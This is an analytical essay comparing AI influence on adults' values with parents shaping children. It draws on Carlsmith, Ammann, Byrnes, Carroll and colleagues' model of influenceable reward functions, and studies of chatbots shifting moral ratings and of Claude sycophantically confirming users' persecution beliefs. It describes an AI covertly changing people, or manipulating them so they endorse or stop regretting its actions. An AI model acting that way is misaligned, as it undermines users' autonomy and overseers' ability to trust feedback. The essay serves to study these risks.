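Carlsmith contrasts two ways of getting a person who loves joy. One is to create Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice, who cares only about paperclips. The other is to break into Alice's house while she sleeps and alter her brain. Only the break-in overrides values that someone already has. Raising a child falls between the two, because the child exists but has few values to override. An AI that changes an adult's values is closer to the break-in, because the adult already has values.

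The difference between children and adults is not absolute. Carlsmith thinks adults are still partly malleable, and that friends, lovers, artists and teachers all shape one another's deepest values. An AI that held real conversations with people would probably shape their values too. It would be odd to allow a novel to change someone's outlook but forbid an AI ever to do so.

Still, the comparison with clay is dangerous when a more capable being uses it. Carlsmith notes that it would be monstrous to build a superintelligent being's values out of what a baby wants now, such as milk and toys. But he would not want paperclip-lovers to say that he is like that baby, and that they may therefore ignore his values and raise him to love paperclips. A sufficiently capable AI could say the same about any of us. The best answer is that a baby's values carry little weight because she has barely formed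 any, not because her parents are cleverer. An AI's greater knowledge may be a reason to correct an adult's factual mistakes, but it isn't a reason to treat her settled values like a baby's.

### Who directs the change?

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann proposes judging a change in a person's values by how it happens, not by whether the new values are good. By her test, a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it.

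Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommendation system suggests videos about it, then becomes obsessed within weeks. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, but Finley's is harder to classify. The system serves a company's interests and may encourage compulsive watching, but it puts far less pressure on Finley than the cult puts on Elsa.

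Ammann calls the account provisional and says it still needs testing against cases such as parenting and education. Suppose two parents teach their three-year-old to share her toys, using praise, example and the occasional telling-off. Unlike Daniel, who set out to appreciate jazz, she did not set out to become generous. She can't see where the lessons are leading, and although she can protest, her parents decide whether to stop. By Ammann's test, her generosity looks less legitimate than Finley's love of jazz, since Finley could at least close the app. Nearly everything else that parents teach in the first few years would do just as badly on this test.

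We could require only that parents give a child as much self-direction as she can manage at her age. They might let their daughter choose which toys to share, and pause the lesson when she is too upset to learn. But a one-year-old can direct almost nothing, so this standard would let parents shape her in almost any way.

A better version of the test is whether the parents are making the child more or less able to direct later changes in her values. Teaching her to share, and explaining why, passes this test, but teaching her that doubt leads to hell fails because it damages that ability. Like Haji and Cuypers's standard for a child's first values, though, this version may be too lenient about small deceptions that do no lasting damage to her reasoning.

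Parents need this more lenient test because a small child cannot direct her own moral education. Most adults can direct changes in their values, so an AI should have to meet Ammann's original test with them. Suppose a woman of forty tells an AI that she would like to worry less about money. The AI can suggest ways to do this, and she can stop trying whenever she likes. If the AI instead decides on its own that she cares too much about money, and slants its advice for months to change her, she is not directing the change, and she cannot choose to end it because she does not know it is happening.

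Ammann accepts that the test will sometimes forbid a good change. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

### Children grow up

A child's dependence is temporary. The boy whose parents drove the long way home from Nana's house noticed at two and a half, and most children eventually know enough to recognise a parent's tricks. They can then complain, compare notes with their siblings or leave. When Dworkin describes parents as wagering on a child's later recognition, he also assumes that she will one day be able to judge.

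People may never be able to judge a more capable AI the way grown children can judge their parents. In ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), Hinton predicts that people will one day fail to understand some of what AI tells them, just as rats don't understand prime numbers. If he is right, adults could permanently be in the position of a five-year-old who can't check when the playground closes. An AI could not then defend its tricks as parents defend some of theirs, by saying that the child will soon outgrow them.

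People may never become able to judge a more capable AI the way grown children can judge their parents, but this difference may be smaller than it looks. A patient can judge whether a surgeon lied to her without understanding surgery, and people could check an AI's statements against records or with the help of other AIs. Some children also never become able to judge their parents, because of a severe disability or an early death, and their parents still owe them honesty and care. People would have to impose limits on the AI in advance, as the law does for parents, because they could not count on noticing harm later, though this doesn't show that the AI would treat them badly.

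### Parents steer badly and have rivals

The twin studies suggest that parents have limited power over how their children turn out, and school, friends and siblings all pull them in other directions.

In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined a group escaping these limits. Science would one day let a single generation decide the values of all later ones, and a small minority of that generation, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would hold the power. As Carlsmith explains, Lewis thought the conditioners would have vastly more power than earlier teachers and, unlike them, would not regard themselves as bound by any morality beyond their own wishes.

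Lewis compared earlier teachers to old birds teaching young birds to fly, and the conditioners to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He gave the example of a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. The father is passing on what he takes to be the truth if he believes this himself, but he is conditioning his son if he only finds it useful for his son to believe it.

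Noggle would make much the same distinction, because he judges influence by the influencer's own view. By this standard, it matters whether an AI's statements reflect its own best view or someone else's purposes. TechCentral.ie points out that a few powerful companies build AI, and that their systems will reflect the outlook of the people who can afford to build them. If a company trained an AI to make customers want the company's products, that AI would be a poultry-keeper, even if it sounded like a caring parent.

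Carlsmith thinks Lewis defines tyranny too broadly. Lewis's argument implies that if there is no objective morality, every parent who teaches a child to be kind is a tyrant too. Carlsmith also denies that people are less free because somebody chose their values. In his example, Bob can still think for as long as he likes about whether to make joy or paperclips, even though his creator knew which he would pick.

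Sincerity is not enough either. Carlsmith argues that even if one set of values were objectively true, it would be wrong to brainwash everyone into holding them. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by directly adjusting his neurons. He cares whether people agree to an influence, understand what they are agreeing to, and are free to refuse.

An AI that could predict people's reactions well would come closer to having the conditioners' power than any parent does. People would still have friends, books and AIs from other companies, so it might have plenty of rivals, but these would help only if they were independent of it. Hohl wants neighbours, relatives and godparents to give a child other views, but they can't do that for her, or for each other, if they all take their opinions from the same AI.

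### Parents were once children

Every parent was once a child, and can remember how it felt when an adult lied or became cold towards them. Parents have also experienced their own wants changing as they grew up. No AI has grown up this way, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports that Hinton describes AIs as "alien beings". An AI may therefore misjudge what people will object to, or miss a harm that any parent would recognise.

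But parents can remember their childhoods too fondly, as Gardner warned, and hearing parents of deaf children did not grow up deaf themselves. An AI trained on large amounts of human writing can draw on far more accounts of childhood than one parent can. Knowing how manipulation feels also does not stop people from manipulating others, as con artists show. This seems the weakest of the differences, because an AI could learn much of what parents know from having been children, and parents often ignore that knowledge.

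### Does anyone have to shape an adult?

Parents can't be neutral simply by not intervening, but an AI can often leave an adult's beliefs and preferences as they are. A woman who asks an AI about her tax return doesn't need it to improve her attitude to money.

This difference could disappear if people used AI for almost everything. The woman's newspaper, her doctor and her children's teachers might all rely on it. AI would already have shaped her values a great deal, and nobody could say what she would have wanted without it. If the AI then refused to discuss whether she should have another child, its silence could influence her much as a parent's silence does.

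Carlsmith makes a similar point about the values of future generations. If one group doesn't try to shape those values, it leaves them to chance, natural selection and the side effects of other decisions, or to other people who do try. He sees no reason to think either is always better than careful, deliberate influence.

Even so, an AI could choose its methods, like the passenger on the packed subway train. Carlsmith also notes that shaping someone's values on purpose looks much more like tyranny than shaping them by accident. An AI that everyone used would affect people's values whatever it did, but it would not have to pick particular values and steer people towards them.

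### Is there a line between counsel and manipulation?

To hold an AI to any of these standards, its makers would have to specify what counts as manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody has found a principled line between changing people's goals in a good way, through counsel, and in a bad way, through manipulation.

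Byrnes wants to design an AI whose motives resemble those of kind people. An AI that cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, so he hoped to give it an aversion to manipulation as well. But that requires a definition of manipulation that a very capable AI could not stretch.

Byrnes thinks the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. This assumes that a chain of causes begins with someone's will, but everyone's desires have earlier causes. The better an AI can predict those desires, the less sense it will make for the AI to treat some of them as truly the person's own. Byrnes adds that people often choose the word to fit their feelings, saying that a leader they like inspires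 people and one they dislike manipulates them.

He considers several rules that might replace the everyday idea:

| Rule for the AI | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Leave people's goals as they would be if the AI did nothing | True information changes goals too |
| Move people only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection | There may be no definite conclusion, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to want this |
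| Don't aim at any particular result in people's minds | Explaining something well means aiming to be understood, which can change what people want |
| Avoid large effects on people | True information can have large effects |
| Do only what people judge to be good | An AI could gradually change their judgement |

The AI researcher Max Harms suggested the first rule only as a stopgap, and Byrnes later conceded that he may have overstated his objection to it. Byrnes also thinks we should judge an influence beforehand rather than in hindsight, since a brainwashed person would be happy to have been brainwashed. Rawls's psychiatrist faces the same problem with his patient.

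One reader replied that a natural definition of manipulation probably exists. The reader argued that a general intelligence has to divide big problems into smaller ones, and that it would fail if the parts of its mind working on them kept overwriting each other's goals. Any capable AI must therefore have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating one another. Byrnes answered that human minds aren't divided into such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater to wear that evening doesn't ruin it in a hot dryer, because she still has the evening in mind. Even if the reader is right about the parts of one mind, those parts serve a common goal, and an AI and the people it talks to may not have one.

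Byrnes is right that no existing definition settles every case, as the disagreement over the red and blue coats shows. But part of the idea of manipulation doesn't depend on his picture of free will. Bob gave Ahmed a false belief, regardless of what caused Ahmed's desires. Developers could therefore forbid an AI to lie or make false threats without solving Byrnes's problem.

That would still leave out influence that uses only true statements. An AI could change what the woman of forty wants without telling her anything false, by choosing which facts she hears and in what order. The churchgoing couple had to forbid their daughter to meet outsiders to control what she heard, but an AI that most people relied on for information could control what they heard without forbidding anything.

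## What happens if an AI aims at people's later endorsement?

Developers could try to avoid having to define manipulation by training an AI to do whatever people will later be glad it did. The people the AI had influenced would then decide whether the influence was acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out what such an AI would do and compares it with seven alternatives.

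### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In a standard model of AI training, the AI takes a series of actions, a reward function scores each one, and the AI learns to get the highest total. The reward function represents what the user wants and normally stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it change, as people's beliefs, moods and values do, and they let the AI's actions change it. Different versions of the same person can then give the same action different scores, so developers have to decide which version's scores count.

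In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the AI stops. The original Bob gives each exposure -100 and each step without one +10. The altered Bob gives each exposure +100 and each step without one -100. Suppose the AI acts three times:

| Who judges | Always showing Bob the theories | Always doing nothing |
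|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | -100 - 100 - 100 = -300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Bob as he is at each step | -100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 30 |

If the initial Bob judges, the AI should leave him alone. If Bob judges moment by moment, the AI loses 100 points on the first exposure because he judges it before it has changed him, but the next two exposures more than make up for the loss. With only two steps, leaving him alone would score better, by 20 points to 0. If the final Bob judges, even one step is enough to make exposing him the better choice, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he looks back on it.

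An AI that aims at Bob's later endorsement therefore gains 270 points by changing him. He would give three steps of inaction -300, so he thinks the AI was right to do what it did and isn't just content with how things turned out.

Someone might object that the scores were chosen to produce this result. If the original Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could give the first exposure -1,000, and leaving him alone would then have the higher moment-by-moment total. Carroll and colleagues reply that the altered Bob could raise his own scores in return, and the two could keep answering each other with more extreme scores indefinitely. The objection doesn't help when the final Bob judges, because his total excludes the original Bob's scores.

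Carroll and colleagues also give a happier example with exactly the same scores. Diana is tired, scrolling on the couch, and wants her AI personal trainer to leave her alone. If it nudges her into exercising, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. The circularity objection applies here too, because no rule based only on the scores can treat the two cases differently.

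Some existing training methods roughly resemble these rules. Video recommendation systems often count clicks as they happen, which is close to letting Bob judge at each step. Chatbot developers have people compare finished answers, which is closer to letting the final Bob judge. An answer that flatters or misleads a rater has already done so by the time the rater scores it.

Making an AI plan less far ahead would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, an AI judged moment by moment will do best by permanently changing a person if it plans far enough ahead and the change leaves the person more satisfied on average than any course without it. A short-sighted AI can't pursue such long-term gains, but it also ignores long-term harms. It might show people clickbait because they click on it now, even though this will make them trust its recommendations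 less later.

### Choosing a different judge

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows a problem with treating the initial self as the safest judge. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He won't pursue it without an AI's encouragement, and if he does become a poet he will hate it. An AI that serves the initial Derek keeps him writing, however miserable he becomes. One that serves the final Derek does the same until the last step, then stops encouraging him, so that he wants to be a poet again when he looks back.

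The table shows what the AI would do under each of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare, when it starts with the original Bob or with Derek before he has written anything.

| Whose judgement counts | Convert Bob? | Push Derek into poetry? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | No | Yes | Locks in early values, including bad ones |
| The person at each step | Yes | No | Rewards making people easier to please |
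| The person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Misses delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | No | Yes | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| The person at each step, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | No | No | Often allows only inaction |
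| One privileged self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Someone has to choose the self |
| Every self the person could become | No | No | Often allows only inaction |

Locking in early values can do harm. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that aimed to satisfy his initial values would have kept him one, and would have converted him back if he had lost interest. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

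Another standard is the values a person would have developed without the AI. This avoids the problem, because people change their minds on their own. But it rules out some of the best reasons for using an AI, since people go to a therapist or a teacher partly to change in ways they otherwise wouldn't. It also fails in Derek's case, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to one person and treat it as a case of giving one of that person's selves priority over the others.

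The advantage of this proposal over waiting for the final Bob's verdict is that converting Bob doesn't change what his idealised self would say, provided the extrapolation starts from Bob before the AI has influenced him. But nobody can ask that self, so people would have to trust the AI's prediction. Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement on Bob, and Humphrey's test for teaching children a belief system had a similar problem. Even a well-chosen ideal doesn't guarantee that the AI will bring the person closer to it. If the AI gave priority to the preferences of Derek's ambitious self, for example, it would turn him into someone who no longer shares the ambition.

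### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI may influence someone only if the person's current self and every self they could become would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI should pick one where no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. The original Bob rates three exposures at -300 and inaction at 30, so the rule forbids them, even though the altered Bob would be very happy with them.

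This is close to Howard's comparative test, since both depend on the view of the self that the AI or parent would not bring about. But Howard asks whether each self would be glad or sorry about the option that produced it. Both Bobs would be glad, so her test gives no answer unless the altered Bob's gladness is unreasonable or adaptive. The veto gives an answer because it treats inaction as the default. Under the veto, the Fratellini father should also leave his son's legs alone, whether or not the old clown's approval was adaptive.

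The veto has two drawbacks that Howard's test lacks. First, it requires inaction to be a neutral option. Inaction is never neutral for parents, and it may not stay neutral for an AI that people rely on for everything.

The other drawback is that unreasonable possible selves also get a veto. Suppose an AI could convince a woman that all medicine is poison. The version of her who believed this could forbid the AI to tell the actual woman about a useful vaccine. The more ways an AI has of changing people, the more selves it has to satisfy, so a very capable AI might not be allowed to do anything. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious, and say that if it leaves no room for useful action, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

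### Limiting how much an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also think that rule too conservative. They regard changes in preferences as natural and propose to limit their size and speed instead. At each step, the developer estimates the person's expected preferences with the AI and under a baseline, and measures the gap between them:

gap at step t = distance(expected preferences with the AI, expected preferences under the baseline)

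No single gap may exceed a set limit, and all the gaps together must stay within a total budget.

Suppose the forty-year-old woman who worries about money would stay at a worry level of 50 out of 100 without the AI, and that the AI's advice lowers it to 47, then 44, then 41 over three weeks. The gaps are 3, 6 and 9, which add up to 18. A weekly limit of 10 and a total budget of 20 would allow this. But if her worry stayed at 41 in the fourth week, the total would rise to 27 and exceed the budget, because the formula counts a change again each week it lasts. The weekly limit doesn't quite control speed either, since it would let the AI move her the full 10 points in the first week.

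Developers could fix these details, for example by measuring the change from one week to the next. A harder problem is that the formula compares averages. An AI that was equally likely to make her a miser or a spendthrift might seem to have no effect on her.

The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI teacher with a human tutor, and accept that "no intervention" is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction. The limits also treat a shift towards kindness the same as an equal shift towards cruelty, so Kanwal and Tran add other rules. For example, the AI must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and the person must not regret the result at the end. The last rule relies on the final self's judgement again, but the limits restrict how far the AI can go to win that self's approval. This combination seems better than either part alone, though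 it would do little for someone whom a small push could convert.

### Chatbots that argue about morality

Such limits are worth having only if AI can shift people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if they had rated an act above five and for strictness if they had rated it below. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

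| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Avoided moral topics (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation, so it is safer to conclude that the effect lasted. The effect also barely extended to how severely participants thought the wrongdoer should be punished, so "moral values" may overstate what changed.

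The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. This drift could have been mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The neutral conversations might not have revealed it, because ratings of their scenarios averaged close to the middle and drift from the two ends could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

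They also conclude that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because the participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice someone trying to persuade them and still like that person.

### What users like and what they regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary chatbot use, where most chatbots have no secret instructions to change someone's morals. It covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. An AI classifier rated each conversation's "disempowerment potential", meaning how far it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values.

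The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for a problem of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Claude agreed too readily more often than it made things up, which was rare. For instance, it confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or government agents were watching them. Users also asked for this, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?".

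Nothing here suggests that Claude planned to change anyone, so this is not manipulation on accounts that require intent. Klenk's looser definition fits better, since an assistant that confirms whatever a frightened user suspects does so whether or not there is good reason to believe it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down over roughly a year. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and so did those in which a user had visibly taken on a false belief. But the share was well below average when a user had visibly acted, or made a value judgement, against their own values.

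The researchers' summaries of about 50 cases of each kind suggest why. Users who came to believe in conspiracies ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and lost money, yet most went on believing. Users who sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". They still knew how they would speak to someone they loved, and could see that the message didn't fit. The believers judged the conversation by beliefs it had helped to form, as the altered Bob would.

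If this pattern is general, later endorsement is least useful as a warning where the influence has gone deepest. But the evidence is limited. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who had regrets a month later and never told Claude. People who rate a chatbot may also differ from those who don't.

Training chatbots on such ratings could teach them to disempower people. During training, developers often score a chatbot's answers with a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to draw disempowering answers from a chatbot. They generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model pick the best. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as the answers overall.

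So this preference model did not push strongly towards disempowerment, but it didn't protect against it either. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so we can't infer from this result what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings alone.

### The companies' own standards

OpenAI promises in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. This promise mainly concerns what people do with the models. In a February 2025 summary, OpenAI also said that the models themselves should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

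OpenAI has revised the *Model Spec* several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe changes in August to how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false or unsupported premises. The second change applies to users who want a chatbot to confirm that someone is persecuting them. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a revision on 29 October clarified the guidance on human intent, oversight, memory and personalisation. The last two matter here because an AI that remembers a user for months can learn what that user will welcome.

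OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models should not pursue it on their own initiative. They should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, partly out of respect for human autonomy. A model that does this does not set out to improve people and win their later endorsement. But it may still steer users for the purposes of whoever instructs it, as C. S. Lewis's poultry-keeper does with his birds. Protection against that depends on OpenAI's promise about manipulation.

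Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement, and says in *Claude's Constitution* that it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It adds that clear rules make most sense when mistakes are very serious or when the model's judgement may not be robust enough. By that reasoning, there is a good case for a firm rule against changing people's values without their knowledge. A person whose values the model has changed may only thank it, so the model may not get the complaints that would follow bad judgement about, say, travel plans.

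A model may not follow its developer's written standards. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, gave GPT-4.1 an average of 79% on OpenAI's own standards, but a lower score on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models.

### What if the AI can produce the endorsement?

An AI that only predicts what people will later endorse may be harmless, as when it warns someone that a bridge is unsafe, to use Mill's example. The danger arises when the AI's action also shapes the person who will later judge that action.

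One possible safeguard is to ask what people would endorse on reflection, instead of what they say afterwards. This helps if they were in a hurry or lacked some fact. It doesn't help much with the altered Bob, who could reflect for years and still approve, especially if the AI supplied most of the information he reflects on.

Disclosure is another safeguard, because many tricks stop working once the person knows about them, as the coat question would if the parent explained it. But Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's views on social issues even after an explicit warning about the bias. A capable AI could also use only methods that people wouldn't mind learning about, or first change people so that they no longer object to its methods.

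Disclosure therefore protects people best if it comes before the influence and they can refuse. This distinguishes Diana's case from Bob's. On a day when she has plenty of energy, Diana could ask her trainer to nudge her even when she complains, whereas Bob never asked to be nudged. By Ammann's test, Diana would also have to be able to stop the nudges, which can conflict with her earlier request. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which Alice asks her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Her earlier consent doesn't settle which request the AI should follow.

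Predictable regret is a useful limit on parents because they have limited power to prevent it, but it is a weaker limit on a capable AI. If developers penalise an AI whenever users regret what it did, the AI can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by changing users so that they don't regret its actions. Claude's believers lost their reasons for regret without anyone planning it, and an AI trained with this penalty could learn to produce that result reliably.

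Developers could avoid this problem by asking people whom the AI has not influenced. They could give the AI's advice to only some volunteers, then show the others a full record of what the AI did and ask whether they would want the same. Those without the advice might undervalue changes that people appreciate only from experience, as a child undervalues playing the piano well. The method would also stop working once almost everyone got their advice from the same AI.
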